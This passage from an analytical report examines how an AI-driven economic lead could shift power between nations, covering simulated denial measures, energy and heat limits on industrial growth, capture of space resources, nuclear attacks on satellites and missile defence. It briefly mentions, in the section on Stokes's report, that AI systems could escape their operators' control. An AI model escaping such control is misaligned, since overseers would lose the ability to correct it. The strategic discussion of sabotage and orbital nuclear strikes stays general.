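| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Even when the strong version of denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by about 1.3 years on average with an intelligence explosion and by about seven years without one.

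Sytsma also varied the size of the gap at which the follower stepped in. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked about 25 per cent of the time at the earliest trigger points, and its success rate fell quickly as the gap grew. Without one, the lead grew more slowly, and strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier trigger points, while the medium and weak versions lost more of their effect with delay. In these slower cases, strong denial at a fivefold gap saved three times as many followers as weak denial. Sytsma's general conclusion is therefore too simple for slower leads. He says that weak measures taken early do better than strong measures taken late, and that a policy that works at a twofold gap may fail at a fivefold or tenfold one.

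The measures do poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because they are mild. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, in runs where λx can be as high as 0.50, so the leader's technology usually keeps improving itself. A follower that could do more damage to the leader's research would presumably do better, but the report does not test stronger measures.

### What a nuclear rival might conclude

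Intervening would help a rival most while the gap was small, but that is also when it would have the least evidence of danger. A small lead looks much the same whether it is about to shrink or grow too large to close, and the quantities that determine which will happen are hard to measure from abroad. Satellites can count data centres, but only the companies could know how much their AI improves from customers' use of it. Sytsma warns that a government that waits for proof may lose its chance to intervene, and that each further delay does more harm than the last.

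This pushes a rival to act early, at the risk of acting unnecessarily. The leader never got a hundred times ahead in about half of the simulated contests, and in about 95 per cent of those without an intelligence explosion. A government that feared permanent decline might accept that many false alarms, especially if it thought the measures had few drawbacks.

How long a rival would wait would also depend on the kind of lead it believed the leader had. If the leader was pulling ahead through investment and deployment, strong denial would still usually work at a fivefold gap, so the rival could wait for better evidence. If the rival believed an intelligence explosion had begun, it would think it had little time to act, and even strong economic measures taken early would fail about three times in four. It would then have reason to consider harsher methods such as sabotage.

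Some rivals would have no economic measures to take. The United States can restrict China's access to advanced chips, but Russia has no comparable economic leverage over the United States. Such a state would be more likely to intervene early through spying, sabotage or threats.

The model includes no military response, and Sytsma leaves open how an economic lead would translate into military power. His definition of a decisive economic advantage excludes large outside shocks, and a war would be one. A follower with nuclear weapons could therefore still change the outcome after losing any economic means of doing so. This might make it more patient than the model implies if it expected its second-strike capability to last. If it expected to lose that capability too, it would have military as well as economic reasons to act early.

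### Turning AI into national power

In *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate its rival. It would have to put the AGI to work on specific valuable tasks, and the AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. In some cases this might be unworkable.

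RAND's model allows for part of this objection, because it separates the quality of a country's AI from its deployment. It does not cover how wealth turns into power. Stokes lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Loss of control could weaken the country that got AGI first. The RAND model excludes this possibility by assuming that AI systems reliably do what their operators want.

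History gives some support to the view that wealth eventually becomes power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that one country usually sustains faster productivity growth than its rivals, becomes the leading economy and then converts that position into geopolitical and military strength. But most of the examples predate nuclear weapons, and the process takes a long time. If the conversion stayed slow while growth became very fast, a rival might see the leader's economy pull far ahead years before the leader could turn much of that advantage into power.

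It may be unclear which country is leading. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the overriding goal it is in Silicon Valley. According to Sytsma's summary, China could gain an advantage without the best models because it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale. Each government could therefore believe it was falling behind, Washington because of China's factories and Beijing because of American AI.

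CNAS recommends opening diplomatic channels on AI with China, but also rehearsing when and how the American government might intervene to keep China from building AGI. If China builds it first, CNAS wants the government to be ready to reverse-engineer or steal the technology. Stokes gives this advice despite doubting that AGI would bring dominance automatically, so a government can start planning to stop a rival without being convinced that the rival's lead would become permanent.

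## Industrial expansion on Earth and the limits of one country's territory

Neither Davidson's growth equation nor Sytsma's model includes land, metal or heat. A real AI leader would need more land and metal, and would give off more heat, each time its output doubled. If it outgrew its own territory, it would want things that its rivals own. How soon that could happen depends on how fast industry can multiply and how much energy a country can collect inside its borders.

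### How fast factories could build more factories

In an industrial explosion, robots and factories build more robots and factories, so the number of human workers no longer limits growth. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. An automated economy could reinvest far more, and its robots need not be expensive. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

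Forethought's essay *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, puts the early doubling time at about a year. Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), reaches a similar figure using US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. Binder calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if AI and robots did all the work and no other technology improved. The figures below assume that plants run around the clock, as in wartime, and each row adds a further cost to those above it.

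| Cost added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel become twice as capital-intensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in transport and construction | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The last row depends on a political choice. In Binder's example, two countries start with equal output and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. Governments that feared being outgrown would therefore have a strong reason to hold consumption down.

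Growth would start more slowly than the table suggests, because today's economy makes few robots and too few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Later doublings might be much faster. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a solar grid designed to reproduce quickly, with thin panels that last only a year. Such a grid could double every ten days to a month. That limit applies only to energy, and the longer supply chains for robots and chips might slow the economy's growth.

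Jones and Tonetti project that automation will be gradual, adding only 19 per cent to output by 2060. If they are right, no country will come near the limits of its territory for a long time.

### An energy budget for the United States

The United States has about 9 million square kilometres of land. Averaged over day and night, summer and winter, about 190 watts of sunlight reach each square metre. If panels turned 20 per cent of it into electricity, the whole country could produce

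9 × 10¹² m² × 190 W/m² × 0.20 ≈ 340 terawatts (TW)

where a terawatt is a trillion watts. The country now uses about 3 TW, so there is room for roughly a hundredfold rise, or nearly seven doublings, before it needs anyone else's land.

The figure for sunlight is slightly too high, since Alaska makes up about a sixth of the land and is much darker than Arizona. Even so, the result of 38 watts per square metre is close to Binder's estimate that panels on all the world's land would produce about 6,000 TW, or 40 watts per square metre. The figure for present use probably understates the room for growth, because it consists mostly of fuel, and Binder assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel. A fully electric United States could do what it does now with less than 3 TW, which would leave room for up to one and a half more doublings.

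No government would cover its farms, forests and cities with panels, but halving the area covered reduces the possible growth by only one doubling. If panels covered a tenth of the country, an area larger than Texas, they would produce 34 TW, which is eleven times present use, or about three and a half doublings.

Other changes would push the limit back. The United States claims exclusive rights to the resources of about 11 million square kilometres of ocean, and floating panels there would add a little more than one doubling. Panels that were 40 per cent efficient would add another, as would halving the energy needed per unit of output. Halving energy use may be hard in heavy industry, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, a ratio that has barely changed in decades. An economy growing at full speed would also contain far more heavy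 industry. In Binder's calculation, machinery rises from 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 per cent to 20 per cent. AI might still find unexpected savings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that automated research could bring a century of technical progress in less than a decade.

Nuclear power would remove the land limit almost entirely, since reactors take up very little space, but all the heat they produce adds to what the Earth's surface already receives from the sun.

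China has slightly more land than the United States, and at the same sunlight and efficiency it could produce about 360 TW. It already uses between 5 and 6 TW, so it has room for about six doublings. A small leader would have much less room. Allowing for its stronger sun, Israel, which Kokotajlo thought might outgrow the world from a six-month lead, could produce about 1 TW if panels covered the entire country. That is a twentieth of what the world uses today. Reactors would not solve the problem, because if Israel used 20 TW of nuclear heat, it would have to get rid of about four times as much heat as it receives from the Sun. A small leader would have to build most of its industry abroad or in space, and foreign governments could tax or seize whatever was on their land.

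### Whether home territory is enough to outgrow a rival

The estimates here assume that energy use rises in proportion to output and that the rival's economy does not grow. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, so it would need fewer than three doublings to produce 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output. Solar panels on less than a tenth of American land could supply the energy. At market exchange rates, the American economy is only about one and a half times the size of China's, so reaching the same share against China would take just over six doublings and panels on nearly 60 per cent of American land.

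Foreign land would then delay the leader's energy limit only briefly, though it would be tempting. Australia has somewhat less land than the United States, so leasing all of it would provide less than one extra doubling. All the land on Earth would provide only four more doublings than American territory alone. At one doubling a year, conquering the whole world would postpone the limit by about four years. Conquering a single nuclear-armed rival would postpone it by a year at most, and few governments would risk nuclear war for so short a delay.

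Territory matters more after the leader's growth stops. Davidson points out that a leader would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and that other countries would then catch up. If China eventually covered its land with equally good solar panels, it would produce about as much energy as the United States. The United States could therefore outgrow China on Earth alone only temporarily, unless it kept China from copying the technology or took resources from elsewhere.

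### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the present amount at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, from about 20 TW of energy use. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap 2.7 watts per square metre. If the whole world used a hundred times as much energy and got it from nuclear reactors or fossil fuels, waste heat would reach 4 watts per square metre, about the same as the effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide.

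For small amounts of heat, Balbi and Lingam give the warming as

ΔT ≈ T₀Q / ((1 − A)S)

where T₀ is the Earth's average temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects (0.3) and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre). A hundredfold rise gives about 1.2°C. They regard such results as underestimates, because the formula leaves out any further changes that the warming causes in the atmosphere.

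They also describe two more dangerous thresholds. Warming of about 6°C might cause biodiversity to collapse, and at about 42°C the planet could begin to lose its water. By their full equation, warming would reach the lower threshold after about nine doublings of world energy use and the higher one after about twelve. They expect a planet whose energy use grows by 1 per cent a year to become uninhabitable within 1,000 years. If energy use doubled every year, this would take little more than a decade.

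If the United States alone raised its energy use a hundredfold, the heat would average about 0.6 watts per square metre worldwide and warm the planet by about 0.2°C. The United States itself would warm far more. According to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, waste heat over the continental United States averaged 0.39 watts per square metre in 2005. A hundred times that amount would warm the country by about 11°C if none of the heat escaped. Much of it would escape, and researchers quoted by NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, found that energy use in cities can warm regions thousands of miles away by changing air circulation. A country leading in AI would therefore have its own reasons to avoid such growth long before a rival threatened it.

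Solar power adds much less heat than a reactor because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight. The electricity turns into heat when someone uses it, but that replaces heat the ground would have released. The extra heat comes from panels being darker than the ground they cover. If the ground reflects 20 per cent of the light and a panel reflects 10 per cent and turns 20 per cent into electricity, each watt of electricity adds about half a watt of heat. A typical reactor adds about three watts. Panels on pale desert would add more heat than panels on dark soil. Power beamed down from space would also add new heat, so a leader would have to move industry itself off the Earth to avoid the problem.

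### Fossil fuels and emissions

Carbon dioxide would cause a dispute sooner. The United States emits about 5 billion tonnes a year, and the whole world emits nearly 40 billion. If American industry doubled in size three times with its present mix of fuels, American emissions alone would match today's world total.

Oil would also run short early. Current technology can recover about 1,500 billion more barrels. Binder estimates that doubling the world economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels and that growing it fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion. Natural gas could last until the world economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer.

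A leader could avoid most of this by switching to electricity, but it would grow more slowly. In Binder's model, an economy running on solar panels and batteries doubles every 18 months, compared with 11 for one running on cheap fossil fuels. If oil and gas became five times as expensive to produce, the fossil-fuelled economy would double every 14 months, and its advantage would shrink from seven months to four. A leader that wanted to grow quickly might still burn fossil fuels first and build solar panels later, and the resulting warming would affect its rivals too. A clean industrial explosion could alarm Russia more than a dirty one, because Russia relies largely on oil and gas exports and would lose its main customers.

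### Minerals and processing

In *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, Van de Graaf (2025) expects energy, chips and minerals to determine which countries dominate AI. Binder is less worried, because mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output and even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Iron and aluminium, the main metals in machinery and buildings, are plentiful.

Copper is the bulk metal whose supply is hardest to expand. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would mean mining about as much again. If the economy grew tenfold, miners would be working ore with about 0.15 per cent copper, down from roughly 0.5 per cent today. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and Binder cites an estimate that extracting them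 takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Before that point, manufacturers could switch most electrical uses to aluminium, whose wires must be thicker but weigh half as much. Covering the United States with the solar grid in *The AI Industrial Explosion* would take about 300 million tonnes of copper, less than a third of known reserves.

Metals that a rival controls are a more serious problem for a leader. Dysprosium, which keeps powerful magnets working at high temperatures, comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Iridium, used in some equipment for making hydrogen, comes from a few deposits in South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe, and the world produces only 7 or 8 tonnes a year. Binder's cost estimates assume that anyone who can pay can buy. But a rival that was being outgrown might refuse to sell, and China has already imposed export controls on rare earths.

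A rival could hinder the leader more by refusing to sell ore than by refusing to sell refined minerals. China refines most of the world's rare earths, but an industrial explosion would let the leader build factories quickly, so it could replace foreign refineries within a few years. If it lost access to a deposit, it would have to find another one, redesign its machines or pay the rival's price. Motors can use magnets without rare earths, but the usual substitute stores about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Such refusals would slow the leader down but give it little reason to start a war.

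### The seabed and the high seas

Some of the scarcest metals also lie on the ocean floor, outside any country's territory. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, holds an estimated 21 billion tonnes of potato-sized nodules. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, they contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the known reserves on land, and more than four times the known land reserves of cobalt.

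The law on who may mine the seabed in international waters is in dispute. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of mining there. China and Russia have joined the convention, but the United States has not and issues permits under its own law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied under that law to mine in international waters and expects an answer from NOAA by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups have sued over NOAA's handling of the application. The US government has much clearer rights in American waters, where it awarded its first exploration leases for deep-sea mining in November. A company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents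 an acre, according to Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026).

The United States is thus already willing to let companies mine a shared resource without international approval, even though its economy is growing at only about 2 per cent a year. A leader whose industry doubled every year would have far more reason to do so. However, its rivals could also send ships, and any country could collect nodules without invading a nuclear power.

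Building on the ocean could cause a worse conflict. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold. That is roughly nine times what Binder's grid could collect from all the land, so it would presumably require panels across much of the ocean. The high seas are open to ships of every country, including submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Thousands of floating power stations could also carry sensors to detect those submarines, so a rival might see the stations as a threat to its second-strike capability even if the leader built them only for energy.

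### Which limits the leader would meet first

The table lists these limits in order for the United States, assuming that other economies stay the same size and energy use per unit of output does not change.

| Limit | American doublings | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Oil runs short | 2 to 4 | Electricity |
| American emissions equal today's world total | 3 | Solar or nuclear power |
| Panels cover a tenth of American land | 3.5 | More land at home, sites offshore or leases abroad |
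| Copper ore approaches the point where costs jump | 5 | Aluminium |
| Panels cover all American land | 7 | Leases abroad, the high seas or nuclear power |
| Nuclear waste heat matches a doubling of CO₂ | 9 | Solar power or industry in space |

The table shows no need for the leader to take a nuclear rival's land during the first seven doublings. The leader could get most of what it lacked through trade, since many countries without nuclear weapons have sunny land or metal ore to sell. Trade works less well when the seller is the rival being outgrown, and it does not settle who may use the high seas.

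Waste heat is the only unavoidable source of conflict between growing countries, because all energy use produces it, whatever the technology. If every country grew together on nuclear power, waste heat would warm the Earth as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide after energy use had doubled fewer than seven times, before most countries ran out of land. Solar power would delay the problem, but continued growth on Earth would eventually warm every country, whatever its government had agreed to.

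Most of the disputes would come close together. If the first two doublings took six years, as Binder expects for electricity, and each later one took 18 months, the United States would go from its second doubling to its seventh in seven and a half years. American growth would look fast but manageable to rivals for the first six years, and they would then have those seven and a half years to negotiate over emissions, minerals and the oceans.

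## Capturing energy and materials in space

The second argument in Forethought's essay is that a country could outgrow the world by taking resources that nobody owns yet, above all the sunlight that misses the Earth. A country that kept adding solar panels on its own land would run out of room after about seven doublings, and its rivals could eventually catch up, but space has no such practical limit.

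### How much sunlight misses the Earth

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and each square metre receives 1,360 watts, so the planet intercepts

1.28 × 10¹⁴ m² × 1,360 W/m² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W

or one part in 2.2 billion. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth's share of sunlight is about 8,500 times that amount, and the Sun's whole output is about 19 trillion times.

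A country that collected even a millionth of the Sun's output would have far more energy than everyone else on Earth. If it turned 20 per cent of that into electricity, it would have about 200,000 times as much electricity as China could get by covering its entire territory with solar panels. Collecting all of the Sun's output would take about 38 more doublings after the seven that American land allows.

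Davidson assumes that raw materials would not run out first, which seems reasonable. If collectors weighed a kilogram per square metre, surrounding the Sun with them at Mercury's distance would take about an eighth of Mercury's mass. All the asteroids in the main belt would supply only about 6 per cent of that, so capturing all the sunlight would require taking apart planets or large moons. Capturing a millionth of it would take only a few small asteroids.

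### Making a lead permanent or creating one

Davidson's more cautious claim about space resources is that a country could take them in proportion to the size of its economy and so make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the AI leader produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. If it took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy before other countries caught up, they could later copy all its technology and still have only a ninth as much energy between them.

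Under this claim, a rival becomes negligible only if it was already nearly negligible. The countries left with 10 per cent would have about two trillion times the energy the world uses today. They could probably defend themselves, and they would still have a lot of influence over the future.

Davidson's bolder claim is that capturing resources in space might be winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60 per cent of world output could end up with more than 90 per cent of the solar system. He does not try to settle whether this is possible, but notes that other countries might foresee it and insist on their share, since a leader that took everything could then dominate them.

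### What could let one country take nearly everything

Launch capacity alone would not decide which country captured more energy and materials in space. No rocket fleet could lift enough panels from the Earth to collect a noticeable fraction of the Sun's output. The leader would have to send up a small set of machines, a "seed", that could build more machines from lunar or asteroid rock. A country with ten times its rival's launch capacity could land a seed ten times as large, but that is a lead of only 3.3 doublings. If both seeds doubled every year, a rival that started three years and four months earlier would have just as many machines.

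Economic size matters even less. If two countries each sent a seed in proportion to their economic output, one with 60 per cent of world output would start 0.6 of a doubling ahead of a rival with 40 per cent. If the seeds doubled every year, the rival could cancel that advantage by starting seven months sooner.

A large head start matters much more when industry doubles quickly. The table gives the leader's share if both sides send seeds of the same size, use equally good machines and keep expanding until everything is claimed.

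| Time for space industry to double | Leader starts 6 months earlier | 2 years earlier | 5 years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% | 80% | 97% |
| 3 months | 80% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 month | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Davidson expects yearly doublings on Earth soon after AGI. At that pace, the leader would need a head start of nearly seven years to take 99 per cent. Monthly doublings would cut this to about seven months, but they could hardly continue across the solar system, because a spacecraft with present engines takes more than six months to reach Mars. Monthly doublings are more plausible on a single body, such as the Moon.

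The leader might also occupy the best sites. A few ridges near the Moon's south pole get almost continuous sunlight and lie close to craters that contain ice, and both the United States and China want to build there. Mercury has plenty of metal and gets nearly seven times as much sunlight per square metre as Earth. Holding these sites would make it easier for the leader to start, but all of them have substitutes. The Moon, for example, has more than enough mass to surround the Sun with collectors.

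Collectors close to the Sun might exclude latecomers more effectively, since they would shade whatever is behind them. A complete shell inside the Earth's orbit would leave the Earth in darkness. The leader could prevent this by leaving a gap, giving up less than a billionth of its energy. But the rival would then depend on the leader to keep the gap open, and few governments would regard that as being left in peace.

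A rival with its own rockets could respond by sending a seed too. If its seed were a tenth as large as the leader's, arrived at the same time and doubled as fast, the rival would end up with 9 per cent of the solar system. That would be far cheaper and safer for it than a nuclear confrontation. To prevent this, the leader would need a lead of several doublings in technology that the rival could not copy, or would have to be willing to destroy the rival's machines, which would go beyond outgrowing it.

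### The law on taking resources in space

The Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967, binds the United States, Russia and China. Article II forbids countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. Article I lets all countries explore and use space. The treaty does not specify who owns ore a company has mined.

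In 2015, the US Congress passed a law that lets American citizens own, use and sell resources they extract in space. Congress also stated in the law that the country was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Supporters compare this with fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own the fish it catches without owning the ocean.

The United States and seven other countries took the same view of extraction in the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles they signed in 2020. The Accords also provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, in which others should give notice and avoid harmful interference. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Russia and China have not signed.

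Russia and China have both objected to the American approach. When President Trump issued an order in 2020 to promote the commercial use of space resources, Russia's space agency compared it to the seizure of colonies. The agency's head also called the American Moon programme too centred on the United States. A military commentator quoted in Chinese state media compared the planned accords to Europe's seizure of colonial land. Russia would rather settle the rules at the United Nations, and the two countries are planning their own lunar research station.

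The fishing comparison works well for a company that removes a few tonnes of ice but badly for self-replicating industry, because a country that turned an entire asteroid into machines would effectively own it. Safety zones are supposed to end when the operation does, but a self-replicating operation might never end. If the leader's collectors left other countries no usable sunlight, that would come close to appropriation by use. Davidson intends a route that breaks no international norm. Proportional capture might still qualify, but winner-takes-all capture very probably would not.

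The law might still do little to slow the leader. No court can force a great power to leave an asteroid alone, and any member can withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice. A clear breach would matter to the rival mainly as a warning and as a justification it could give other governments for its response.

### Launch and orbital industry in late 2026

Starship, the largest rocket ever built, first reached orbit on 28 September, after 13 suborbital test flights. It released 26 Starlink internet satellites and came down in the Pacific three hours after launch (Spaceflight Now, *Starship returns to Earth*, 2026). Its maker, SpaceX, wants to catch and reuse both stages. On the second orbital flight, on 13 November, the company called off an attempt to catch the booster (Dinner, *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*, 2026). The next flight is due on 16 December at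 the earliest. A 33-day gap would be SpaceX's shortest yet between Starship flights (Lausson, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*, 2026).

NASA hopes to land astronauts on the Moon with a version of Starship in 2028, but each landing will need several tanker flights to refuel the lander, and Spaceflight Now considers the date doubtful. China aims to land two of a crew of three by 2030, launching the crew and the lander on separate rockets (Fan and Li, 2026, *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*). Its Long March-10 rocket still had a test flight ahead in late November, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026). The two programmes are perhaps a couple of years apart, which would matter little unless lunar industry doubled within months.

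SpaceX has the boldest industrial plan, which is to put computing in orbit. In January it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million data centres that would run on sunlight and radiate their heat into space. SpaceX called the project a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use all the energy of its star (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). Three days after filing, SpaceX announced that it was buying the AI company xAI (Milbank, *Space Business Review*, 2026).

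The FCC approved SpaceX's plan for a million orbital data centres on 25 November. Heffernan (2026), in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, puts the full system at 175 gigawatts of computing, which is less than 1 per cent of the world's present energy use. That capacity would have to double about 51 times to match the Sun's output. If each Starship carried 26 of the satellites, the number of Starlinks on its first two orbital flights, SpaceX would have to launch more than seven times a day until the 2040 deadline. Fewer may fit, because the data centres will be 70 to 75 metres long, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

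The licence also offers an early example of a dispute over latecomers. SpaceX asked to be exempt from the usual deadlines, which stop companies from reserving orbits they never use. The FCC instead set loose deadlines, requiring SpaceX to launch one satellite by November 2033 and half of the planned million by November 2038 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). *SpaceX gets FCC permission to launch another 7,500 Starlink satellites* reports that Viasat, a competitor, objected to an earlier SpaceX plan for 15,000 satellites, warning that it would help SpaceX to "foreclose other operators" from limited orbits and radio frequencies. A million satellites in the most useful low orbits would also get in the way of China, which an American regulator cannot bind.

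None of this is self-replicating industry. Nobody has yet built a factory that can reproduce itself from raw rock, even on Earth, and every satellite now in orbit came up on a rocket.

### How a rival could block expansion

That dependence on rockets gives a rival something to attack. Starship has two launch pads in Texas and three under construction in Florida, all on the coast. A missile strike on them would be an attack on the American mainland and would risk nuclear war. Sabotage by drone or hacking would be easier to deny. But an AI leader with fast-growing industry could rebuild a pad within months, so a rival would have to keep attacking.

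Low orbit is more vulnerable. On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The electromagnetic pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, and over the following months they disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit, including Telstar 1, a communications satellite that NASA launched the day after the test.

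Only a few dozen satellites were in orbit then. By November 2026 there were more than 11,000 second-generation Starlinks alone. SpaceX's data centres would orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. In 2001 the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency warned that one warhead of 10 to 20 kilotons, far smaller than the one in Starfish Prime, could disable every unhardened satellite in low orbit within weeks or months.

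American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites. They linked the project to Cosmos 2553, which Russia launched in 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, where radiation is high. Russia denied any such plan, but in April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. A nuclear power does not need such a satellite to attack others, because it could detonate a warhead from an ordinary ballistic missile as it passes through space.

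This kind of attack has some appeal for a rival that is being outgrown. Because it would probably kill nobody on the ground, the threat would be more credible than a threat to destroy a city. The attack would also do more damage to the leader as the leader put more of its economy into low orbit. But it would destroy the rival's own satellites, which would hurt China much more than Russia or North Korea, and it would destroy those of neutral countries. The leader might also treat any nuclear explosion as the start of a nuclear war.

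The attack would delay expansion without ending it. Trapped radiation ruins satellites that spend months in it, but a robotic cargo ship on its way to the Moon crosses the worst region in hours. The leader could shield its satellites, wait for the radiation to fade or move its industry higher. If space industry doubled every year, losing a year would set the leader back one doubling. That could be decisive in a close race, but a leader seven doublings ahead would still be six ahead. To cause further delay, the rival would have to repeat the attack and risk retaliation each time.

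### Why a rival would see a military build-up

A rival would find it hard to treat a space industry as purely civilian. In May the US Space Force gave SpaceX a $2.29 billion contract for a satellite network to connect military sensors and weapons around the world (Reuters, *US Space Force awards SpaceX $2.29 billion contract*, 2026). The network will have hundreds of satellites in low orbit. The general in charge of the Golden Dome missile defence programme has said the network is part of that system, according to the Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper. The Space Force is also developing satellites to track aircraft, a task that is increasingly dangerous for military planes.

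SpaceX's proposed orbital data centres could exchange data by laser with its Starlink satellites. The same company, rockets and orbits would then serve AI, internet customers and the American military, and a rival could not be sure what each satellite did. Rockets cheap enough to launch a million data centres could also launch interceptors to shoot down the rival's missiles.

The law permits much of this. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies, according to the trade publication Defense Daily, but it does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. Ordinary industrial equipment would also still have military potential. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that technology for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. A mining company that moved asteroids would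 have that technology. An asteroid would be a slow weapon and easy to see coming, but a weaker state could do little about it.

### When the rival could no longer block expansion

The rival's ability to stop the leader would shrink as space industry came to need less from the Earth.

| Stage | What it needs from the Earth | How a rival could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit | Everything | Attack launch pads or explode a warhead in orbit |
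| First factories on the Moon | Most machines and spare parts | Stop supply flights or send a missile, which would take days to arrive |
| Factories that import only chips | A small part of each new machine | Stop supply flights for years |
| Self-sufficient industry | Nothing | Destroy it in space, or threaten the leader's own territory |

The third stage could not last long if industry kept doubling. Suppose 1,000 tonnes of lunar machinery doubled every year, and 1 per cent of the weight of the new machinery had to be imported. The tenth year would require about 5,000 tonnes of imports, or about 50 flights carrying 100 tonnes each. The twentieth year would require more than 50,000 flights. The leader would have to learn to make the last few parts in space or accept slower growth. Chips would probably be the last part made there, because they need the longest and most specialised supply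 chain of any product.

Once the space industry was self-sufficient, destroying every launch pad on Earth would no longer stop it. The rival could still send weapons into space, but the leader would have far more machines there to defend the industry. Those machines would soon be spread over distances that missiles take months or years to cross, making the expansion practically impossible to block.

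The rival could still threaten the leader's cities to demand a share of what the leader had taken, but the threat would be harder to believe by then. Destroying New York would not give the rival any asteroids, whereas an attack in orbit a few years earlier might have kept the leader from taking them.

The most dangerous years would come just before the leader could make its own chips in space. A rival could use telescopes to watch the factories spread and count the supply flights, so it would know roughly how much time it had left. It could accept the leader reaching that point if it had a growing space industry of its own, but if the leader had shut it out, it would have to decide whether to act before then.

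## Missile defence and the point at which wealth weakens a rival's deterrent

A rival can use nuclear threats to demand a share of space, or anything else, only if some of its warheads would reach their targets. Missile defence is therefore the most direct way for an AI leader to turn wealth into safety from nuclear attack. If missile defence worked, outgrowing a rival would eventually weaken the rival's deterrent, even if the leader never made a threat.

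### How rich the defender has to be

The usual measure of whether a country can afford a defence is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends on weapons. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026, in the online magazine AI Frontiers) gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor that stops it, a ratio of ten to one. If both countries had equal budgets, the defender would run out of money after stopping a tenth of the missiles.

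A much larger economy could pay that price. If R is the cost-exchange ratio, the leader can cancel everything the rival builds when

leader's output / rival's output ≥ R × (rival's budget share / leader's budget share)

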